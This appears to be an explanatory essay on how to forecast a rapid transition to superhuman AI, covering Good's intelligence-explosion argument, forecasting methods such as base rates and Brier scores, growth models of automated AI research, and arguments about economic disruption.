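# How to Forecast a Rapid Transition to Superhuman AI

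## What is being forecast, and in what terms?

A rapid transition to superhuman AI would take artificial intelligence from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or a few years. Superhuman AI outperforms the best humans across almost all cognitive work, from mathematics and engineering to planning and persuasion. A system that does so only in some fields is narrowly superhuman, as chess programs have been since the late 1990s. How long the transition takes is a separate question from when it happens, and treating them as one question causes a good deal of confusion. No such transition has happened yet, so forecasters have to rely on arguments about how it would come about and on past events that may not resemble it.

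### Good's argument

The best-known argument comes from the British statistician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

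Muehlhauser (2012) traces the idea back to Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Good added a mechanism by which this could happen.

The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the mechanism as a chain of premises in *The Singularity* (2010). The premises are that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, that it will soon pass the most intelligent human, and that soon after that it will be as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others, such as a nuclear war or a decision to forbid the research. Laying out the premises makes it easy to see which one an opponent must deny. Chalmers acknowledged that the argument assumes there is such a thing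 as intelligence and that it can be compared between systems.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument alone does not establish this. A machine may be able to design its successor and yet need ten times the effort for the one after, in which case the sequence continues but slows down. Whether it speeds up instead depends on feedback, specifically on whether the machines get better at finding improvements faster than the improvements get harder to find.

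Current definitions of an intelligence explosion include its speed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that squeezes years of advances into months or less. The paper has more than twenty authors from universities, AI companies and policy institutes. The feedback loop can now start once AI systems are good enough at AI research to take it over, whereas Good's version required a machine that beats everyone at everything.

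### Three meanings of "singularity"

Writers often call the transition to superhuman AI "the singularity", but the word has caused confusion because it has at least three meanings. Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, presented them as rival schools of thought.

One meaning of "singularity" is accelerating change. Technology helps to produce more technology, so change in the recent past understates the change to come. The strong form of this view, associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which a forecaster can use to predict when AI will reach a given threshold. Another meaning is the intelligence explosion, Good's loop. In its strong form, which Yudkowsky compared to a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The third meaning,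 from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, is a point past which prediction fails. He described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) also quotes an earlier use of the word by John von Neumann, but Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind.

These ideas support one another in their mild forms, but Yudkowsky pointed out that their strong forms conflict. For example, extending a curve of computing power to 2099 assumes that minds smarter than ours will not change its pace, which contradicts the intelligence explosion, and that we can predict what happens after they arrive, which contradicts Vinge. The suitable forecasting method therefore depends on which idea the forecaster adopts. If change accelerates along a steady curve, extrapolation (continuing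 a pattern fitted to past data) is the right tool. If there is an explosion, extrapolation works up to some point and then greatly underestimates the change. If Vinge is right, a forecaster can perhaps estimate when smarter minds will arrive but not what will follow.

People still use "singularity" in different senses when they argue about whether it has arrived. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reported in the summer of 2026 on executives who thought that AI might already have passed the threshold beyond which people cannot predict its advance. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the idea "laughable", but he took the word to mean a step beyond AI that can do anything a human expert can do, so he and the executives were not disputing the same claim. On accelerating change, the neuroscientist Anil Seth noted in the same article that from any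 point on an exponential curve, the stretch ahead looks impossibly steep and the stretch behind looks flat, so feeling that we are at a critical point is no evidence that we are.

### Four questions that people run together

A person who asks whether to expect any of this may be asking one of several things:

- When will superhuman AI arrive?
- How fast will the transition be?
- How disruptive will it be for society?
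- Will the result be good or bad?

A forecast date means little unless the forecast also specifies a milestone. Good's machine had to surpass any individual. Chalmers's last step is much higher, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Google DeepMind, describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. Two forecasters using different milestones could agree about every event of the next decade and still name different years. The field's usual word for the expected wait is "timelines", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people use it for different milestones and only the careful ones specify which.

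How quickly AI improves beyond human level is a separate question from when it reaches that level. In 2010 Chalmers said that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Yet he considered "within years" a reasonable guess for the steps after human level. It is also possible that AI will match people soon and then improve only gradually.

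A fast transition inside AI laboratories need not bring equally fast change to the rest of the world. Chan and colleagues note that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments take time, factories need specialised materials and firms have to comply with regulation. Genewein and colleagues take seriously the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI may prove a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone and slow enough for societies to adapt. But Genewein and colleagues also argue that disruption could come without superhuman AI, if the abilities of today's systems become so cheap that cognitive work turns into a commodity.

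Disruption can be beneficial as well as harmful. A cure for every known disease would disrupt medicine and pensions. Chalmers lists such a cure among the possible benefits of an intelligence explosion, and the end of the human race among the possible dangers.

Good was more confident about some parts of his forecast than others. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) said that an explosion would "clearly occur" once someone had built a good enough machine. In the same passage, transcribed by Stafforini, he left open whether it would lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of humanity. He thought that would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. He was only moderately confident about the date. His 1965 paper called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent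 machine would be built within the twentieth century. The fact that none was built counts against his judgement of dates, but it is hardly evidence against his claim about what such a machine would do, since there has not yet been one to test it on.

### The forecaster's tools

"More probable than not" expresses a degree of belief, since there are no repeated cases from which to calculate how often superhuman AI arrives. Someone who gives it a 20% chance of arriving by some date should regard odds of four to one against as a fair bet. Evidence then moves the figure up or down. Good was a Bayesian, a statistician who treats probability this way. According to Gizmodo, he gave the existence of God a small positive probability because somebody who starts at zero can never learn from evidence. A forecaster who starts at 0% or 100% on an intelligence explosion can't learn from evidence either.

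A forecaster can choose a starting figure by looking at past cases they consider similar. These cases are the reference class, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred among them. A student who has handed in twenty essays, three of them a week early, has a base rate of 15% for being a week early. Forecasting from such a record is called taking the outside view. The inside view starts from a model of how this particular case works. For example, the student might reason that the reading is done, the plan is clear, and writing five hundred words a day will finish the essay a week early.

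The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the terms "inside view" and "outside view". Buehler, Griffin and Ross (2002) report that Japanese students expected, on average, to finish their essays ten days before the deadline, but finished one day before it. The same students said they had usually finished earlier essays one day before the deadline. They could have taken the outside view by basing their predictions on that record, but they did not. The record was a good guide because the new essay was very like the earlier ones. It is much less clear which past events are similar enough to superhuman AI to guide a forecast.

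Once outcomes are known, the usual first standard for judging forecasters is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

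The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell the wet days from the dry ones. For each question it takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not, and squares it. The forecaster's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

- if the event happens, (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
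- if it does not, (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A score of zero is perfect, and a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Exaggerating confidence makes the expected score worse. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect an average of 0.16 from saying so (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64) but 0.20 from claiming certainty. Both measures need many forecasts. Superhuman AI will arrive once or not at all, so forecasters have to build a track record on smaller questions that resolve sooner, and skill at those may or may not carry over.

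All these tools rely to some degree on the past, which becomes misleading after a regime change, meaning a change in the process that generates the data. Relations fitted to earlier data then no longer hold. Suppose the owner of a café on a main road has predicted her lunch trade from the traffic count for ten years, and has been right to within a few meals. Then a bypass opens. Her records and arithmetic are sound, but her forecasts now fail because the drivers who still come past are locals on their way home, who do not stop for lunch. Another ten years of the old records would not have helped her foresee this, but taking the inside view and checking the council's road plans would have. A bad February is not a regime change, because trade falls but the old relation between cars and lunches still holds.

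Most of the data on AI progress come from years in which people did the research. If AI systems take over that work, a different process will drive progress, and the past trend may no longer hold. Chan and colleagues describe an intelligence explosion as a qualitative shift away from rapid but largely steady progress. However, anyone can rescue a failed forecast or dismiss an unwelcome trend by claiming that the rules have changed. The claim is useful only if the person making it can say beforehand what will change and how to tell when it has.

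### Why the matter is live

In November 2026 the research group METR published a report on how far AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and forecasters began publicly revising their predictions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), though most people in that community still place the extreme risks a few years away. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the report, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. By contrast, the technologist Ramez Naam had argued in September, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), that AI could automate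 only short stretches of research and that diminishing returns would reduce the gains. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, doubts in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that this is the right argument to have. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separated two of the questions. The report moved him strongly towards an earlier date for fully automated AI research, but only moderately towards an explosion once that date comes. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the published version, so most people in this dispute have not seen it.

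## Why might AI progress speed up suddenly?

AI could speed up its own development because AI systems can do more and more of the work of AI researchers, such as writing code and choosing, running and interpreting experiments. A company that gives part of this work to AI has in effect hired more researchers, who help build the next system, which can do a larger part of the work. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that this feedback loop exists, but they disagree about whether each round makes the next one faster, and by how much.

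### The loop, step by step

Suppose a company has an AI system that can do everything one of its researchers does, at about the running cost of today's systems. It could then run as many copies as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate how many that would be. OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. If expert-level systems turn out to be much more expensive to run, the number would be proportionally smaller.

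These researchers would also work quickly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, says today's systems already work at about ten times human speed. Since they don't stop at night or on weekends, he estimates each would do about fifty times as much work in a week as a person.

The automated researchers then improve the software, meaning the algorithms, data and methods used to train and run AI. If they halve the computing needed to run a copy, the same chips can run twice as many copies, and the company can use the extra copies almost at once. Better chips also speed up AI research, but they depend on factories that take years to build. Recent analyses therefore focus on a software-driven explosion, in which the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

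Engineers already use software running on existing chips to design new ones, and this feedback hasn't caused an explosion in progress. Chan and colleagues think AI research may differ because AI systems would contribute much more to developing their successors. As they take over more research tasks from people, each improvement would speed up more of the research. At full automation, even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

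But a workforce a hundred times larger does not guarantee faster progress. Researchers duplicate one another's work, and the remaining problems tend to be harder. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on whether the workforce grows fast enough to outweigh these effects.

### The model

The usual model comes from the economics of innovation. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the effective amount of research labour. The rate at which software improves is

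dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress extra labour brings. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles their progress. If it is 0.75, doubling the number raises progress by only 68%, because researchers get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a team of fixed size can keep improving the software by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, that percentage falls as the software gets better.

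While people do the research, E depends on how many of them there are. After full automation it depends on A, because software that runs twice as efficiently allows twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. So E = kA, where k is a constant, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the proportional pace of progress:

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

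Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as the software improves. The growth rate falls if r is below 1, and growth stays exponential at a steady rate if r equals 1.

To see why the threshold for r is 1, suppose the software has just doubled in quality. This doubles the available research labour, but ideas are now harder to find, so maintaining the same growth rate takes 2^(1/r) times as much labour as before. If r is 1.5, it takes 1.59 times as much, which is less than the labour available, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.8, it takes 2.38 times as much, so progress slows down.

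As an illustration, suppose β is 0.5 and λ is 0.75, which makes r 1.5, and software efficiency is growing tenfold a year when full automation begins. The growth rate is proportional to A^0.25. It doubles after about ten months and is ten times higher after about 1.6 years, when the software is 10,000 times more efficient. In the equation, efficiency reaches infinity nine weeks later, which is impossible, so the model must stop applying before then.

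If λ is 0.4 instead and everything else stays the same, the pace at r = 0.8 falls by half in about 4.3 years. By then the software is about a thousand times more efficient than at the start, and its efficiency is still more than tripling every year. So an r below 1 rules out acceleration, but software can still improve a great deal if the loop starts fast.

The model assumes that full automation has already happened, so it does not describe the years in which people and machines share the work. It also assumes that experiments use no computing, training takes no time, and software can improve without limit. In the model, better software only adds more researchers of the same ability. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself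 more intelligent.

### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill (2025), who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1, but they are very uncertain. The 90% credible intervals, which each have a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third interval excludes values below 1.

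To work out how fast progress would accelerate, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They start from an estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

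A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 2.6. This is odd, because in the theory as Ord presents it λ is at most 1, since researchers duplicate work and have to coordinate. Even if r is right, the value of λ affects the speed. With λ at 1 and the same r, the same calculation gives a tenfold pace after about 23 months rather than 17. So r alone determines whether the loop accelerates, but forecasting a date also requires separate values for λ and β.

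The estimates of r could be too high or too low. Computing power grew very quickly during the period the data cover, and some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when there is a lot of computing power but fairly small ones when there is little. With a fixed stock of chips, r would therefore be lower than the historical data suggest. However, most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise r. The estimates may also miss the value of better researchers rather than more of them, since a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

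The data are crude. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, and the boundaries of a field are a matter of judgement. The existing estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a system, but the number of automated researchers depends more directly on how efficiently the trained system runs, and nobody knows whether r is similar for both.

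Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, examined how uncertainty about r affects the timing. In their version of the model, improvements arrive at random moments, but the threshold is the same, so an explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise. In an illustration that they stress is not a forecast of real AI development, they gave r a spread of values matching the interval from 0.73 to 2.09. This produced a 74% chance that r was above 1. In those cases, the median wait for the explosion was 17 months, but there was a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The long waits come from values of r only slightly above 1. At those values, the loop accelerates so gradually that for years it would be hard to distinguish from steady progress, so it matters little whether r is just above or just below 1.

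### What could slow the loop

Chan and colleagues discuss four frictions: diminishing returns, limits on computing and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that simply take time. Most of the critics' objections concern one of these.

The oldest objection to a sudden speedup is that research has diminishing returns. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first and never replaced. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that giving the work to machines would not remove the difficulty, because it lies in the problems themselves. Garicano and Imas make a similar case about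 AI. According to Noahpinion's summary, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more in research spending. They also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

The standard model already assumes that ideas get harder to find, which it represents with a positive β. To stop the loop from accelerating, they must get harder to find faster than the growing workforce can compensate. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling while research productivity fell eighteenfold, because the industry kept adding money and people. An automated loop would supply the extra labour itself. The evidence from Garicano and Imas is more relevant than the evidence from drugs or chips because it comes from AI. But research spending pays for computing as well as people, so we can't infer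 r from a rising price per unit of progress alone.

Thorstad adds that even a modest decline in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many cycles. That is true, but the growth of the workforce compounds too, and if λ and β stay fixed, whichever effect is stronger at the start stays stronger. The objection is stronger if β rises as research continues. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because physics limits what any software can do, but they don't know how much progress is possible before then.

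Computing power could become the limit much earlier. Automated researchers need to run experiments, and millions of them would have to share the same chips. Chan and colleagues report an analysis by Whitfill and Wu (2025), in which the limited data available suggest that a software-driven explosion is not possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not be enough, because they reduce the computing needed for the experiments and for the largest training runs by the same proportion. The constraint is much weaker if small experiments can show how large systems will behave. Researchers can already predict some features of large systems from very small ones, and better research might extend this. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, which seems right. Naam is more pessimistic. According to Noahpinion, he thinks faster progress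 would take exponentially more computing and money, and that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe.

Data could also run short. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly avoided this limit by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This works where a computer can check the answer quickly. Much of AI research meets this condition, since an agent can change a training method, run it and see whether the result improves. Patel relies heavily on this similarity when he predicts that AI will become as good at AI research as it has become at mathematics. In biology, feedback is slower and more expensive, so a loop that transformed AI research might produce systems that are only narrowly superhuman for some time.

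How much AI speeds up research might depend more on the tasks it can't do than on the ones it can. Thorstad points out that if nine tenths of an algorithm can run faster and the rest can't, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Likewise, if people still do a tenth of research at human speed, progress can accelerate at most tenfold, even if machines do the rest instantly. This limit rises as the human share shrinks, from twofold when people do half the work to a hundredfold when they do a hundredth. In reply, Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) in which an explosion is possible despite such bottlenecks, provided that automation of both software and hardware research advances quickly enough. The model shows only that an explosion is possible in principle, and there are no good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate or for how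 long.

Finally, some steps take time no matter how many researchers there are. Large training runs, for example, can last three months or more. By Chan and colleagues' figures, software improving at ten times the present pace would become twice as good about every two weeks. If each new system still needed a three-month training run, each would have to be roughly a hundred times better than the last to maintain that pace. Developers might avoid this by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by making training faster. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

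### How long each cycle takes

Ord's analysis addresses this last problem. In the standard model, when r is above 1, A goes to infinity at a definite date, so its graph approaches a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote. As far as Ord knows, nobody working on these models expects infinite progress. But a process heading for an asymptote makes most of its gains shortly before that date, as in the nine weeks of the example above, so it matters whether real AI research could follow such a curve even part of the way.

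Ord concludes that this is harder than the standard model suggests. The model treats feedback as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately contributing to the next, but real feedback comes in rounds. When a microphone is too close to a loudspeaker, the howl builds up in steps, and each step lasts as long as the sound takes to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone. At thirty metres that is about a tenth of a second, too short to notice. A round of AI research can take months. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations and diseases.

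Suppose that every round takes three months. Any period then contains a limited number of rounds, and each adds a finite amount, so A cannot reach infinity by any date, however large the gains are. If each round squares A, it goes from 10 to 100, 10,000, and then 100 million. This growth is faster than any exponential, but it has no vertical asymptote.

An asymptote requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds must shorten quickly enough. If they take a year, then half a year, then a quarter, and so on, they are all over within two years. But if they take a year, then half a year, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, the total time has no limit and there is no asymptote. Ord proves that an asymptote requires both that the rounds take a finite total time and that A keeps growing past every level. Gains can shrink from one round to the next, as long as they don't shrink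 too fast. An asymptote therefore depends mainly on the rounds getting shorter, which the standard model doesn't include.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this kind in 1985. In his example, computers double in speed in two years, and automated researchers running on them do the work of speeding them up. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the process reaches infinity after four years. In reality, companies would still need time to build the faster chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research institute Forethought, argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI does the research. It also considers AI that shortens the training of its successors. Ord treats this as the software version of Solomonoff's idea, but expects training times to reach some minimum too. In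 Li and colleagues' model, any fixed delay in the feedback likewise prevents A from going to infinity.

Some rounds of improvement already take only seconds, as when an AI system rewrites its scaffold, the program that gives it tools and organises its work. But Ord thinks that improvements to such a small part of the system would soon run out if nothing else changed. Better methods for the main training run take months to try, and a successor to the most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades to develop. He thinks it plausible that progress would pass through several phases. At first it would grow exponentially at a speed set by human researchers. As AI took over the research, the rounds would get shorter and the growth rate would climb. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, progress would settle into a much faster exponential, and eventually it would level off. The standard model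 might fit very well while the growth rate was climbing, then fail once the rounds reached their minimum length.

None of this makes a fast transition unlikely. Ord says that a plain speed-up could be dangerous. If automation simply made AI research ten times faster, the world would get a decade of progress every year. But his argument weakens the case for a near-vertical final stretch, and it limits what a measurement of r can establish. Whether a process reaches an asymptote depends on the whole curve, and an estimate of r covers only the part that has already happened. Ord would count returns above the threshold as only limited evidence for an explosion. Rising growth rates would not settle the question either. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is faster than exponential but need not lead to an asymptote.

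### Could the acceleration last?

For the sake of argument, Thorstad grants that intelligence can be measured and that machines may come close to the human level. His main objection is to the claim that self-improvement would then keep accelerating until machines were several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He says such growth is very unusual, so believing in it should take very strong evidence. He criticises one model, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18.

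Rapid growth often levels off. In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to the history of world population. Li and colleagues note that the curve reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad also finds the older arguments for sustained acceleration weak. Chalmers had claimed that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He compared Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a fairly small difference in ability led to the difference between a computer and nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines,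 since many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed what he did. These are good criticisms of Chalmers, but they have less force against Chan and colleagues, who rely on estimates from several fields of AI research and make a smaller claim. Their tenfold acceleration requires software about 360 times better than at the start, and it would be disruptive even if progress slowed soon afterwards. Still, their estimates of r, like the Turing example, describe past returns, which may not continue.

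Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and a similar pattern appears in protein folding and weather prediction. But whether growth is linear depends on the scale. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means that the odds of beating a given opponent grow exponentially. There may be no fact about which scale is the natural one. The feedback loop depends on how much useful research a system can do, and a chess rating is weak evidence of that on either scale.

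### How strong is the loop now?

The value of r describes what happens after full automation. Until then, people supply part of the labour, so AI can make researchers much more productive without making the loop self-sustaining. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) ask when AI systems can keep progress accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power for training. A software-driven explosion cannot begin before that point. Chan and colleagues, citing this work, write that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached this threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

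Naam argues that an explosion is not imminent. He cites limits on what AI can automate and, according to Noahpinion's summary, pointed out in September that AI progress showed no sign yet of accelerating. He and Chan and colleagues agree that no explosion has begun but differ over how close one is. The feedback loop would soon be strong enough for an explosion if automation doubled its strength every few months, but it might never be if the gains were already slowing. It also matters which tasks AI takes over next. Forethought noted in 2025 that AI systems struggled with longer and less well-defined research tasks. As long as people have to do those tasks, their speed limits how much automating the others can speed up research.

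## Why might a fast transition disrupt society, and what could dampen it?

Even a far more capable AI system has no effect outside its data centre until somebody puts it to use or it acts on its own. So a forecaster who expects a fast transition needs further premises to conclude that it will overturn society:

- The systems will be cheap enough to run in very large numbers.
- A shortage of skilled labour is the main thing holding back science and production, rather than slow experiments, scarce materials or the law.
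- Companies and governments will let the systems do the work, or will fail to stop them.
- Institutions will not adapt as fast as the technology changes.

The essay *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* rests on two premises. The first is that AI will probably bring more change in a short time than our species has seen in its whole history. The second is that such change is hard to steer when powerful parties want different things. The second premise is easy to accept. Most of the dispute is about the first, and the case for it comes from work on research and economic growth.

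### A century of technology in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI will probably compress a century of technological change into less than ten years. They ask readers to imagine that everything invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the decade after 1925. The first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and people would have walked on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

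A fast transition could disrupt society because people would still think, argue and hold elections at their usual pace while everything else sped up. If people sped up too, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Their forecast is based on a comparison of how fast human and AI research effort grow. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who could contribute as much, and it is growing because of two trends. First, the cost of running a system of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. For example, a million tokens from GPT-3.5 cost $20 in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model produced as many for about four cents. Second, the computing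 power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends multiply AI research effort by 25 each year, which is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate.

Growth this fast is easy to overlook while the total is small. At 25-fold a year, AI research effort would grow from 4% of the human total to 100% in one year, and to 25 times the human total in the next. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human researchers within two decades, and possibly well within one.

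Because research has diminishing returns, ten times the effort does not bring ten times the progress. In their model, a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the ten years, or to nearly double every year. Their conservative scenario assumes that training runs stop growing once AI draws level, that no software feedback loop starts, and that the other trends slow by about 30%. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year. That makes it ten million times larger after a decade, enough for more than 300 years of progress at the present rate. (Later in the paper they give the conservative figure as ten-billion-fold, but ten years of fivefold growth comes to ten million.)

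The model counts only thinking, but research also needs laboratories, equipment and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the growth they require to 10,000-fold, though they assume the size of this allowance rather than estimating it. Their conservative scenario exceeds the higher requirement by a factor of a thousand. They argue that AI researchers could design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They also point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could make up for slower fields such as drug development.

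This last point supports their claim about progress better than it supports a claim about disruption. Their imagined decade is full of physical technologies such as aircraft, bombs and medicines, whereas a century of progress in pure mathematics would leave daily life fairly undisturbed. To transform the physical world, AI needs some way to handle objects. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect better AI to produce capable robots, which could then build power stations, factories and more robots. Industrial output might double every few years or even every few months. They expect a gradual start, because people would have to build the first robots. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours suggests that car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, might produce between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots instead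 if converted.

### When output can buy more workers

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as a rise in gross world product, the world economy's total output, of more than 30% a year. The world economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% a year, which is roughly the present rate, but in less than three years at 30%.

Firms today can use their earnings to build factories, but they can't increase the number of people available to work in them. Machines accumulate faster than workers, so each extra machine adds less to output. If AI and robots can do the work, firms can build more workers too. Doubling the workers, tools and factories together about doubles output, and the owners can reinvest the extra output to double everything again. Davidson argues that a similar loop sped up growth for much of history, when more output supported more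 people, and that it ended around 1880 as richer families began to have fewer children.

If the new workers also do research, growth can accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, show that this happens when

r + d > 1

Here r is the returns to research effort for the whole economy rather than for AI software. The other term, d, measures how strongly output responds to the inputs that investment can increase. If doubling all of those inputs doubles output, d is 1. This threshold is easier to pass than the one for software alone, because a larger economy also produces more with the technology it already has. For the United States, they use an estimate of r by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020). It is only about 0.32, but growth still accelerates as long as d is above 0.68. The value of d would be lower than that only if output depended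 heavily on things that investment cannot quickly expand, such as land.

Growth could pass 30% a year even without new ideas if digital workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the price of a digital worker from the amount of computing a human brain does. On their central estimate, hardware equivalent to one worker costs about $15,000, and growth that fast requires investing about 20% of economic output, an ordinary rate for a Western country. But the brain may do ten times as much computing as they assume, and the same formula would then require investing all output. Cheaper chips would lower the cost, and they cite a halving of hardware prices about every two and a half years. But they leave out the cost of robot bodies, and an industrial robot for jobs such as spot welding costs around $100,000.

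Output could grow enormously even if people have to keep some of the work. Suppose AI makes nine tenths of all tasks practically free, and everyone moves to the remaining tenth. If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, output rises tenfold. With a moderate degree of substitution, within the range that economists have estimated between machines and labour in the United States, it rises a hundredfold. If people keep a quarter of the tasks and substitution is weak, it rises eightfold. How disruptive this growth is depends on how long it takes. A hundredfold rise averages about 30% a year over 17 years, but 12% over 40 years. Erdil and Besiroglu add that most of the growth would come towards the end, because automating the last few tasks removes the last bottlenecks, so even steady automation could produce a late burst.

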